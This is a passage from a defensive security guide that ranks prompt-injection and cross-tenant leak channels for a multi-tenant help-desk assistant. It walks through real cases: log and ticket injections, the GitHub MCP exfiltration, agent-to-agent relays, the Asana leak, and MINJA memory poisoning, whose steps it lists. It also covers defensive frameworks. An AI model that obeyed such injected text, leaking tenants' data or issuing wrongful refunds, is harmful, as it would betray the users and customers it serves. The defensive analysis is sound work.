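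In Tenet's demonstration, this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code with Cloudflare's recommended setup. Tenet used a similar method on the monitoring service Datadog, where it found more than 2,700 public keys that would let an attacker plant a fake urgent alert. Infosecurity Magazine reports Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, and says that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A customer of either service is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on what it finds.

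The help-desk vendor probably collects errors in a similar way. If its contact page contains a public error-reporting key, any shopper can write to the vendor's error log, and the person reading that log may be an engineer with access to every tenant's data. The retailer's assistant needs a row for errors too. When the refund tool fails, the error message may quote the delivery note that the tool couldn't process, and the shopper's words will then look like a message from the vendor's software.

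### Messages from other agents

Tenet's August research also involved Seer, Sentry's own AI. Seer analysed a fake error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. By then, the text appeared to be Sentry's analysis, with no sign that it came from a stranger's report.

Something similar happened inside a single product in AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration. The text of a user's ticket led one agent to bring in a second, which leaked a restricted ticket. Every access check passed correctly, because both agents ran with the permissions of an administrator who was allowed to open and edit those tickets. Each step was consistent with ServiceNow's view that the behaviour was intended, but the checks covered only whose session it was and ignored who had written the text that made the second agent act.

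Reviewing the first agent alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an engineer who looked only at its tools might decide that a hostile ticket could do little harm. If an agent can call others, the review also has to cover the tools of every agent it can reach, directly or through other agents.

Model providers' rankings give no authority to replies from sub-agents, which are agents that do part of a job for another agent. But when the first agent sends a sub-agent a task, the software often delivers the request as a user message. If the first agent includes a sentence from a ticket in that request, the sentence can reach the sub-agent with a user's authority, even though it had none in the ticket.

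The team can handle this by counting each message between agents as a source when it works out who can put text into a model's context. As with a summary, the message's writers include everyone who could write to anything the sending agent had read.

Suppose the vendor splits the help-desk assistant in two. A triage agent reads tickets and writes a short note on each, and a refund agent reads only the notes and issues refunds. Refunds are still exposed to shoppers, even though the refund agent never sees a ticket, because the triage agent's context contains the ticket body and the ticket fields as well as its system prompt. The note's writers are therefore vendor staff, shoppers, guests and employees. Listing the triage agent as the writer would be like listing a database column as a source, because both only carry other people's text.

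The triage agent may have ignored most of what it read, but nobody can reliably tell from the note what influenced it. In Seer's output, the attacker's fix looked like Seer's own conclusion.

Under this rule, almost every message will list outsiders among its writers after a few handovers. Limiting what one agent can pass to another helps keep the list useful. If ordinary code lets the triage agent send only an order number and one of five refund reasons, a shopper can't use it to send a sentence to the refund agent. The shopper can still influence which reason the triage agent picks, and might get an undeserved refund that way.

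Agents also exchange text through files and command output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own code repositories. In one case, a stranger put commands in the description of a pull request. A bot picked them out, the surrounding software approved them because they looked safe, and the bot posted their output on the public thread. As a result, Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets.

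Meged said of approving the command and publishing its output that "neither decision is wrong alone". The inheritance rule would connect the two decisions. Because the command came from the pull request, the stranger would still count as a writer of its output, and the publishing step could treat that output differently from the output of a maintainer's command. Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported, but he kept finding others, and the last one leaked secrets without any outbound connection to an attacker. In OpenAI's case, when several stages of a workflow shared a workspace, a later stage could treat what an earlier stage had written there as trusted context.

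No one knows how often attacks spread between agents in real products, and researchers have studied these attacks less than attacks on single agents. Chu's survey of 116 papers includes 38 on attacks against the model, its reasoning, its memory or its tools, and 26 on attacks that involve several agents or the wider supply of third-party tools. One person classified the papers, so the counts could be slightly off. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, as one would if a shopper's words passed through the help desk's summaries and saved memory.

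Agents that other companies run are harder to record because the vendor can't see what they have read. Suppose the shop's supplier replaces its order lookup with an agent that answers questions in full sentences. The answer to "where is order 4417?" may draw on the shopper's note, a courier's message or a web page, and the vendor can't work out who its writers are. The inventory should list "anyone" as the writer of that answer, as it does for pasted text, until the supplier documents the agent's sources or returns the order status as one of a fixed set of values.

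## Stores that carry text between customers, users and sessions

A multi-tenant product can put one customer's text into another customer's context through a store they share, such as a search index, a cache or a memory table, without involving any outside service. If the text is private, this is a confidentiality failure, and it can happen without an attacker. If the text contains instructions, it is an integrity failure, because the assistant may follow them with the permissions of whoever is asking.

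### One missing filter

The help desk keeps every tenant's tickets in one database table, with a column that identifies each ticket's tenant. Every search therefore needs a condition that limits it to the current tenant. Suppose an engineer writes a faster search for similar past tickets and leaves that condition out. An employee of the furniture retailer asks how the company has handled cracked tabletops before. The closest match is a complaint about a cracked worktop that a shopper sent to another tenant, a kitchen supplier.

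The complaint includes the shopper's name and address, so the retailer's employee now sees details that the kitchen supplier was supposed to protect. This leak harms the supplier and the shopper. If the shopper also wrote instructions in the complaint, the retailer's assistant may act on them and harm the retailer, perhaps by issuing one of its refunds.

With 500 tenants and 10,000 shoppers each, the omission raises the number of shoppers who can put text into the retailer's search results from 10,000 to 5 million. The set of writers is the same as if the product copied every tenant's tickets to every other tenant.

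Partial fixes tend to help with only one of the failures. If the vendor strips names and addresses from tickets before indexing them, any instructions in them remain. If it adds a classifier that looks for injected instructions, an ordinary complaint containing somebody's address still gets through. Restoring the tenant condition fixes both. People are also more likely to notice leaked data than an injected instruction, because an employee may report a stranger's name in an answer, while the assistant may follow an instruction without anything odd appearing on the screen.

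An agent can spread private text further once the text is in its context, even without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials in files and databases, gave an agent eight trusted servers and 147 tasks with no attacker present, and searched its actions for the planted strings. Some tasks asked only for a summary, a report or a script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. In runs of these tasks, it carried them across a boundary between tools, servers or locations 11.5% to 41.3% of the time, depending on the model. A general reminder to be careful helped little, but the most effective prompt reduced the rate to 0.3%.

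That experiment didn't measure leaks between tenants, because all its servers worked for the same user. But it suggests that pieces of the kitchen supplier's ticket may remain in the retailer's summaries, emails and saved notes even after the help desk's search is repaired.

### The Asana incident

Asana, which sells project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other companies' assistants. In its quarterly report for the period ending 31 July 2025, Asana disclosed "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature" that potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature.

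In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers on 16 June that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed information from their accounts to other MCP users, within the limits of each user's own permissions. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. Asana said the cause was not a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data.

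According to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), the feature was back on 17 June, but Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. While the feature was down, Asana's public status notices (reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, 2025) described the outage as maintenance. A customer who read only those notices would have had no reason to check for a leak.

Asana also asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Asana couldn't delete this text itself because it had gone to assistants run by other companies.

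Other accounts of the incident differ on what failed. PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* says MCP stands for "multi-customer processing" and describes AI-written summaries that included other companies' projects. It dates Asana's disclosure to 29 May, six days before Asana says it found the bug. Adversa AI lists a cache and "cross-tenant memory pools" among the places involved. Asana's statements, which name the MCP feature, should take precedence, but they don't establish the technical cause. Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error.

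PointGuard AI also reports that Asana put the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000. In the investor filing, Asana refers only to "certain customers". Asana notified every customer with a user of the feature, so the figure may count companies whose data was at risk rather than companies whose data somebody saw.

By Asana's account, this was a confidentiality failure. But tasks and project descriptions are free text, so the same flaw could have carried instructions from one company to another company's assistant. Nothing Asana published suggests this happened.

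### Search indexes and cached answers

An assistant usually searches an index, a separate copy of the tickets and articles arranged so that software can find passages with a similar meaning. A filter on the original database doesn't apply to this copy, so the job that builds the index has to attach a tenant identifier to every passage, and every search has to filter by it. Passages from an old import may have no identifier, and the safe choice is to return those to nobody.

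The timing of the filter also matters. Suppose the search takes the 20 closest passages from all 500 tenants and then discards those that belong to other tenants. If every tenant owns an equal share and writes about similar things, the expected number left is 20 ÷ 500, or 0.04, so the assistant almost always finds nothing. An engineer might respond by fetching thousands of passages before filtering. If a second model ranks those passages before the filter runs, other tenants' text has already entered a model's context. Filtering inside the search avoids both the empty results and this exposure.

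Answer caches are easier to overlook, because engineers add them to save money and rarely think of them as storing customers' text. The cache stores each question with its answer. It scores how similar each new question is to the stored ones and reuses an old answer if the score passes a threshold. An employee at the kitchen supplier who asks about the refund period for damaged goods could therefore get the furniture retailer's policy.

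Raising the similarity threshold won't stop the cache from returning one customer's answer to another. Two employees at different companies can type exactly the same question, which gives the highest possible score, and still need different answers. The cache has to search only the same tenant's entries and also account for permissions within that tenant. Otherwise a trainee could receive an answer the assistant wrote for the finance manager from tickets the trainee can't open.

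A cached answer can carry instructions too. An attacker with an account at one tenant could get the assistant to produce a harmful answer to a common question, then wait for an employee at another tenant to ask it. The cache returns the answer without calling the model, so a check on the model's input does not catch it. If the employee then asks a follow-up question, the answer enters the context as one of the assistant's own earlier messages.

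### Conversation histories and saved memory

The application uses a conversation's identifier to load its earlier messages. If the code checks that the user has signed in but not that the conversation belongs to their tenant, any signed-in user who obtains the identifier of another tenant's conversation can read the history and add to it. Another mistake is to keep the current conversation in a variable that persists between requests. This mixes up users' conversations only when two people use the same server process at about the same time, so an engineer testing alone won't see it.

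Saved memory can carry text between tenants when the same person deals with both. The delivery company that the furniture retailer invited as a guest probably works for other shops on the same help desk. If the vendor files memories only under a person's email address, a note from the retailer's session can appear when the same courier opens a ticket for the kitchen supplier. Filing notes under both the tenant and the person prevents this.

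Some products also keep notes for a whole organisation, which makes the assistant more useful to new staff but lets one employee's session affect every colleague's.

How often a planted note reaches the model also depends on how the help desk retrieves notes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of planted memories that take effect in later sessions, compares putting every memory in the context, letting a separate agent manage them, and searching for relevant ones. If the help desk loads every note, a planted one is present in every later session, but if it searches for relevant notes, the planted one appears only when an employee's question resembles it.

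### Planted preferences

The advertisers who hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons were trying to write to AI assistants' memory. Microsoft found the prompts by examining 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, including one that sells security products. Each prompt contained a phrase meant to make it last, such as "in future conversations", and some inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free software generates the buttons, and its promoters advertise it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

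Microsoft counted attempts, and a link in an email doesn't establish that anyone clicked it or that an assistant saved the preference. Microsoft also reports that results varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The count may also be too low, since the searches Microsoft published look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", and an advertiser can use other words.

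A successful attempt could have effects the advertiser never intended. Microsoft points out that many of these websites also have comments and forums. An assistant that has saved a site as authoritative may give a stranger's comment there more weight than it deserves.

### Injecting records through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduces and tests MINJA, an attack on memory that several users share. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory directly. The agent saves past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and retrieves similar records to guide its answers to new questions.

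The attacker picks a victim term and a target term, with the aim that later questions about the victim will get answers about the target. The attack has three parts:

1. The attacker asks about the victim term and adds text that leads the agent to write reasoning steps connecting it to the target.
2. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the agent produces the false connection without it.
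3. The agent saves these exchanges, which now look like normal questions, and retrieves them when another user asks about the victim term.

The paper reports a high success rate across several kinds of agent and many pairs of terms. In the help desk, a shopper using a public chat page could try to link one product's name to another product's refund rule. The attack depends on users sharing memory, and one remedy the paper recommends is isolating it. Separate memory for each tenant would confine the damage to one customer, and separate memory for each person would prevent attacks by this route.

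A follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), examines when the attack fails. Its first hypothesis is that correct records about the victim term will crowd out the false ones. If so, a memory that starts empty would be the easiest to poison, and a new tenant would be most exposed in its first weeks. Another hypothesis is that retrieving more records for each question will make the attack more successful.

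A single success rate can hide where such an attack breaks down. *MemoryDojo* (2026), which tests agents on five memory systems, measures separately whether the agent saves the planted text, whether it retrieves the text later, and whether the text then affects a task. For one later task, the chance of harm is roughly

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(effective, if retrieved)

If those chances were 90%, 50% and 40%, the attack would have an 18% chance of working. An experiment that reported only the first figure would make it seem five times as likely to work. But the record stays in memory after a failure, so the attack can still succeed on a later task.

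Defences built for other injections may not help much here. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that existing defences do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. The help desk's memory job runs after every session, which makes it one of the riskier designs. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each note as the agent saves it is much less effective when an attack goes beyond planting one plainly corrupt record. An attacker can, for example, spread the text over several harmless-looking notes or write one that matters only in a particular situation.

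### A real ticket in the system prompt

Vendor staff can carry text between tenants by hand. Suppose several customers complain that the help-desk assistant drafts stiff replies. A support engineer finds a ticket that an employee of the furniture retailer answered well, then pastes the ticket and reply into segment 1, the system prompt, as an example. The drafts improve, and the colleague who reviews the change sees nothing wrong.

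The shopper who wrote the ticket had asked for a same-day refund and for copies of all emails to go to her brother. These were reasonable requests, not an attack, and in the original ticket they had no authority over the assistant. Now the ticket's text is part of the developer's prompt, which providers train models to obey, and the application sends it with every call for every tenant. The kitchen supplier's assistant might therefore copy her brother on an email about another customer's saucepan.

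Her name and her brother's address have also reached every tenant's context, so any tenant's employee who asks the assistant for a sample reply may see them. If she asks the retailer to delete her data, the retailer can delete the ticket but has no access to the copy in the vendor's code.

A database filter can't catch this mistake because no query ran. The mistake also lets outsiders put text into segment 1, which they couldn't reach before. One of the retailer's shoppers has now written part of that segment for every company that uses the product, so nine of the twelve segments are open to outsiders, up from eight.

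An attacker would struggle to exploit samples that an engineer picks by hand, because nobody can predict which ticket the engineer will choose. An attack is more likely to succeed if software picks the samples from replies that shoppers rated highly, because the attacker can then submit many tickets and rate the replies.

The vendor should invent the sample from scratch. If a model rewords the real ticket, the result still counts as a copy for the writer list. After the vendor removes the sample, parts of it may remain in summaries, memories and cached answers that the assistant produced while it was in place, so the vendor has to record when the sample went in and came out.

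### Models trained on several customers' data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. A vendor might fine-tune a model on thousands of good replies from many tenants. The model can then reproduce unusual strings from those replies, such as a customer's name and order number, in any tenant's session. Someone who could write many of the training examples could also change how the model behaves, for example by training it to approve refunds whenever a certain phrase appears.

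The training text doesn't appear in the recorded context, so an engineer who traces every segment will still miss it. The inventory should include a row for the model that lists everyone who wrote training examples as a writer. Filtering at query time can't remove one tenant's contribution, because training mixes all the examples into the same weights. If a customer leaves and wants its data removed, the dependable remedy is to retrain the model without it. A vendor can avoid the problem by training only on invented examples, or by training a small add-on to the model for each tenant and loading it only in that tenant's sessions.

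### Timing leaks in model-serving caches

Servers that run a model often keep a different kind of cache. When two requests begin with the same tokens, the server can reuse its calculations for that part and start the second answer sooner. If tenants share this cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text, and the attacker may recover more of it by extending the guess a little at a time.

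A shared prompt cache can reveal one tenant's text to another, but an attacker can't use it to change what another tenant's model reads, because the server reuses calculations only when the tokens match exactly. The leak therefore belongs in the vendor's threat model, but not in its list of who can put text into a model's context. The vendor should ask the model provider whether customers share this cache, and find out whether its own tenants do, because the provider may regard all of them as one customer. A separate cache for each tenant removes the leak between them but makes calls slower and more expensive.

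### Separate stores or one store with a filter

A vendor can give each tenant its own database, index and memory table, or it can store all tenants' text together and filter each query by tenant. The database can also add this filter automatically, based on the signed-in user's tenant.

| | Separate store for each tenant | Shared store, filter written in each query | Shared store, filter added by the database |
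|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Highest | Lowest | Slightly above the lowest |
| Code omits the tenant | The query has no store to open and fails | The query searches every tenant's text | The query returns nothing, if the database rule requires a tenant |
| Code supplies the wrong tenant | Exposes one other tenant | Exposes one other tenant | Exposes one other tenant |
| Where mistakes remain likely | Code that chooses the store | Every query that anyone writes | Background jobs exempt from the rule; connections that keep the last user's tenant |

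Separate indexes cost more than a shared one mostly because of small customers. If a search index costs at least $15 a month however little it holds, separate indexes for 2,000 tenants cost at least $30,000 a month, even if all the text would fit in a shared index for a fraction of that. Engineers also have to apply every upgrade 2,000 times, and a tenant whose upgrade fails may be left on old code.

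Tenant filters written by hand become less reliable as a product grows. If 60 queries read customers' text and each has a 1% chance of lacking the tenant condition, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The omission causes no error message, and the search still returns relevant results. A test with two tenants can reveal the omission, but only in the queries it runs.

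For most vendors, the sensible default is a shared store in which the database adds the tenant filter and returns nothing when the tenant identifier is missing. Separate stores are worth the extra expense for customers with especially sensitive data. In either design, the identifier must come from the signed-in session. If the model supplies it when calling the search tool, text in a ticket could cause the model to supply another tenant's identifier and retrieve that tenant's data, even if the stores are separate.

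Separation also has to cover everything built on top of the store. If a vendor gives each tenant its own database but puts a single answer cache in front of all of them, the tenants still share a store.

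## Ranking channels by what injected text could reach

Outsiders can write to eight of the twelve help-desk segments, so the vendor can't decide where to start from a list of writers alone. A channel's danger also depends on what the session reading it can access and do. Injected text in a complaint about a cracked table can do serious damage if the assistant can search every ticket and issue refunds, but little if the session is limited to that one ticket.

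### A record for each channel and session

For each pairing of a channel and a session, the team should record what access someone needs to write to the channel, whose data the session can open, which actions the session can take, and which outbound paths it has, meaning ways for data to reach a place an attacker can read. The table below covers five pairings and assumes that the application issues every refund through one shared account with a $200 limit.

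| Channel | Session | Data available | Actions allowed | Outbound paths | Access the writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket body | Trainee's chat | Tickets open to trainees | Email, refunds | Email, ticket replies, links in answers | The contact form |
| Ticket body | Finance manager's chat | Those tickets and payment disputes | Email, refunds | Email, ticket replies, links in answers | The contact form |
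| Ticket body | Summarising job | That ticket | Saving a summary | None directly | The contact form |
| Ticket body | Vendor's internal support assistant | Every tenant's tickets | None | Links in answers | The contact form |
| Administrator's instructions | Lawyer's chat | Legal tickets closed to administrators | Email, refunds | Email, ticket replies, links in answers | An administrator's account |

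The shopper needs only the contact form in each of the first four rows, but what the shopper's text could reach varies by row, from one ticket to every tenant's tickets. The summarising job can't send anything, but its summaries enter later sessions, so its record should name those sessions and the team should judge the job by the worst of them.

The actions column should list everything the tools permit, even actions the assistant has never taken. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use an injection to make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

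Twelve segments and six kinds of session would make 72 records, but many will be identical and can share a row. Employees with the same permissions count as one kind of session. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* similarly distinguishes the risks of the company's coding agents when they run in automated remote jobs, in the web interface's chat, and on a developer's own computer.

### The lethal trifecta

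A quick test for data theft comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The third condition is easy to underestimate. Willison says any tool that can make a web request meets it, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. EchoLeak, for example, got data out of Copilot through an image.

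Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound path. No single vendor can close that path when users combine tools from several companies.

The help-desk assistant meets all three conditions. Removing its email tool closes one route for leaking tickets, but the assistant can still put another shopper's details in a ticket reply or a link. The trifecta applies until the vendor closes every outbound path.

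Even if it manages that, a shopper can still write a complaint that causes the assistant to refund an undamaged table. No private data leaves the help desk, and the money goes to the shopper's card through the normal payment system. The trifecta concerns only data theft, so it doesn't cover this attack. GitLab's version broadens the third element to autonomous action without approval, which includes damage such as deleting issues as well as leaks.

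### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and extends it to actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

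If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

A refund changes state, so the assistant still has all three Rule of Two properties after the vendor removes email and closes every other outbound path. The Rule of Two therefore covers the wrongful refund, which the trifecta omits.

It can still fail to flag a simpler design. Suppose the vendor moves refunds to a separate agent that can read only the current ticket, which contains nothing the shopper doesn't already know. This agent has [A] and [C]. If [B] means only private data, the agent passes, even though the shopper can still obtain a wrongful refund. If the payment system counts as a "sensitive system", the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The cautious reading is to treat any system that moves money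 as sensitive.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state. He later added a correction, pointing out that untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state can do harm without any private data, although Meta's diagram marks that pair as safe. He admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

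Meta applies its rule "within a session" and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. In the help desk, however, a new session starts with summaries and saved memories that shoppers can influence, so it has property [A] before anyone opens a ticket. One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent, avoids [A] by filtering every data source by author. To do the same, a help-desk vendor would need its map of writers.

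Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session if the change breaks the route from untrusted input to damage. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected text would still be in its context but could not make the agent send out what it then read.

### Toxic flow analysis

Both checklists give one verdict on a whole agent. Toxic flow analysis looks for the particular sequences of tool calls that would cause harm. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced it that July. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so any combination might occur. Twenty tools have 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, which is too many to review by hand. The method turns the review into a search:

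1. Label each tool. A tool can return untrusted content, read private data, or send information to a place an attacker can read. Some tools need more than one label.
2. Build a graph in which each tool is a point and an arrow joins two tools if one call could follow the other.
3. Search the graph for paths that run from untrusted content through private data to a public output.
4. Score the paths and examine the most dangerous ones.

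If five of the twenty tools return untrusted content, six read private data and three send information out, there are at most 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 such three-step paths.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* describes a second kind of dangerous path that combines only untrusted content and a destructive tool. A destructive tool does something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. The wrongful refund fits this definition whether or not the payment system counts as sensitive.

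#### The GitHub MCP case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 26 May 2025) describes one of the first flows that Invariant's scanner found. In the demonstration, the user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could open an issue.

The attacker opened an issue in the public repository and put instructions in its text. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the model, Claude 4 Opus, read the attacker's instructions. It then read the private repositories and put some of their contents into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

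The three labels fit this sequence. Listing issues returned untrusted content, reading the other repositories returned private data, and opening a pull request published it. All three tools worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching its server. Invariant Labs suggested limiting each session to one repository, which removes an arrow from the graph because an agent that has read a public issue can't then access a private project. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but many users set such agents to always allow tool calls.

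Microsoft later worked with GitHub to have the MCP server label its own results. The server marks issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This scheme would be wrong for a help desk, where tickets are private but written by strangers. Ticket search therefore needs both the untrusted-content and private-data labels.

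#### The same method on the help desk

A scanner that labels only tools would also miss most of the help desk's untrusted text, because the application loads the ticket and eight other segments before the first tool call. The team has to add these segments to the graph as starting points. The search then finds several dangerous paths, including these:

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| Ticket body → ticket search → email | Another shopper's details leak |
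| Ticket body → refund | A wrongful refund |
| Refund → refund | A second wrongful refund |

In the last path, text injected into the delivery note in the refund result could prompt the assistant to issue another refund right after a legitimate one. Removing email eliminates only the first path.

### Evidence for toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs' announcement gives no accuracy figures, but *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) does, for nearly the same three labels. The study used a language model to label 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers from their published descriptions, and three reviewers then checked the labels. The reviewers judged 85.5% of the model's labels correct, and the model found 98.0% of the labels they considered correct. But the reviewers worked from the descriptions and the model's own summaries, so these percentages measure how well the model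 interpreted the descriptions, not whether its labels matched what the tools did.

The researchers next ran the tools and confirmed 1,062 of the 5,666 that the first stage had flagged, or 19%. The other 81% aren't all false alarms, since about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get, and others needed expensive setups or didn't run reliably.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues built ten complete paths and tried each one ten times in the coding tool Cursor, with confirmations turned off. Nine paths leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. A path that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email succeeded eight times. One that ran from a web scraper through a project-planning board to a tool for creating folders in a music collection never succeeded, though a search based only on the labels would report it along with the other nine. They suggest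 that a model is harder to lead through tools with largely unrelated functions.

Most over-reporting has one of three causes. One is that descriptions leave out what a tool returns. Snyk's current scanner sends tool names and descriptions for analysis, not the tools' results, so it could flag a tool that reads web pages but returns only a word count. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) found a similar effect when checking agents' configuration files for errors. With the files alone, 54% of its warnings were correct, and adding the program code raised this to 96%. Those warnings weren't about toxic flows, so the percentages don't apply here, but missing code is a plausible reason for false alarms in both cases.

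Another cause is that a model can usually call its tools in any order, so nearly every tool has an arrow to every other, and the search finds a path whenever all three labels are present. The analysis then adds little to the trifecta except the names of the tools. The third cause is that a tool's label ignores the session's permissions. A ticket-search tool can read private data in general, but in a session restricted to the attacker's own tickets it has nothing to leak. The team can use the channel-and-session record to dismiss that path.

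The method also misses attacks. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) acknowledges that its scanner would have missed the attack in which a support ticket led Cursor to leak credentials, because the scanner examined only user-installed MCP servers and the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. The scanner now covers those tools too. Analysing source code, as *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) proposes, can reveal network requests that a description doesn't mention.

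The technology consultancy Thoughtworks called the method "still in its early stages" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025). By April 2026, it described the method as a primary technique for examining agents but kept it in the same category, "Assess" (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026). The help-desk team should use the results as a list of paths to investigate and not read the number of paths as a measure of risk.

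### Impact and likelihood

Microsoft argues that the traditional way to rank risks, multiplying impact by likelihood, doesn't work for AI systems at very large scale. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A frequent failure needs automated controls, whereas a rare but severe one may need only manual escalation and human review.

Suppose each of the help desk's 500 tenants asks the assistant 400 questions a day, which makes 200,000 in total, and one answer in a million leaks another shopper's details. The expected number of leaks in a year is

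200,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 73

Across the whole product, the vendor would have a leak about every five days, and about a 75% chance of at least one in a given week. A single tenant would have one roughly every seven years and might reasonably consider the risk negligible. Microsoft warns that a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. That rate would require billions of interactions a day.

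The 73 leaks are themselves the product of the chance of a leak per answer and the number of answers, so this example counts against careless multiplication more than against multiplication itself. A team underestimates the risk if it multiplies the harm by the chance per answer and leaves out the number of answers.

Multiplying likelihood by impact also helps when money and engineers are limited. Suppose wrongful refunds of $200 happen five times a day, costing $365,000 a year. A large leak would cost $5 million, and the team puts its chance at 0.1% a year, for an expected cost of $5,000 a year. If the team ranks by impact, its engineers work on the leak first while the refunds continue. If it ranks by expected cost, they work on the refunds first, which seems right if the 0.1% estimate is sound.

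The leak has the larger expected cost only if its annual chance is above 7.3%, which is 73 times the estimate. For prompt injection, an error that large is realistic. Zhao and colleagues repeated one attack across several models and applications, and it leaked data in 53 of 75 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of 75 with GPT-5. Those trials used three fixed styles of wording, so even the GPT-5 result is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. Willison summarises an October 2025 test of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which researchers develop against a specific defence over repeated attempts, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

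The better starting point for ranking channels is to group them by the worst outcome injected text could cause, then order each group by the access a writer needs. Product permissions determine that access, so a new model doesn't change it. Multiplying likelihood by impact makes sense for wrongful refunds, because a vendor can count them in its payment records. But the vendor can only guess the chance of a leak that has never happened, and that guess may be out of date when the model changes.

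### The nine segments in order

All nine segments can appear in the same session, where injected text in any of them could try to use the same tools. Their impact differs mainly in what the writer gains. If R(s) is everything a session can read, do or send, and R(w) is everything the writer can already do, the gain is

R(s) \ R(w)

which means whatever is in the first set but not in the second. A shopper who gets instructions into an employee's session gains access to other shoppers' tickets and the power to issue refunds. An engineer who can change the product's code gains almost nothing, because the engineer could already make the product do both.

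| Rank | Segment | Least access needed | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4. Ticket body and attachments | The contact form | Long text arrives intact |
| 2 | 8. Order notes | An order at the shop | Text arrives intact and returns after a refund |
| 3 | 5. Ticket fields | The contact form | The display name arrives intact but is short |
| 4 | 6. Help articles | The contact form, then automatic publishing | A model rewrites shoppers' text, but employees can write directly |
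| 5 | 9. Saved memory | The contact form, then a session that reads the ticket | A model selects and rewrites the text, which may last for months |
| 6 | 7. Past summaries | The contact form, then closure of the ticket | A model rewrites the text, and only similar questions retrieve it |
| 7 | 2. Administrator's instructions | An administrator's account | The writer gains access to closed tickets |
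| 8 | 3. Employee's question, as typed | An employee's account | A trainee gains up to $150 of refund authority |
| 9 | 1. System prompt | Permission to change the vendor's code | The writer gains almost nothing |

At worst, a shopper's text in any of the top six channels could cause a leak or a wrongful refund, so their order depends on how easily a shopper can add text and whether it reaches the model unchanged. A ticket is free to send and can be any length, whereas adding an order note usually requires paying for an order. Both reach the model word for word. An outsider's instructions in an article, a memory or a summary take effect only if they are still there after a model has rewritten the text.

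Small changes to the product would change how some segments rank. Ticket fields would rank first if the template inserted the display name into the developer prompt, and help articles would rank higher if the system prompt told the assistant to follow their refund steps. Text pasted into an employee's question should rank well above the employee's own typing because anyone could have written it, but just below the order notes because an employee has to paste it.

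Administrators rank above employees because they could reach confidential legal tickets, while a trainee gains only a higher refund limit. Multiplying impact by likelihood might reverse that order, because a retailer has many more employees than administrators and a fraudulent refund offers an obvious reward.

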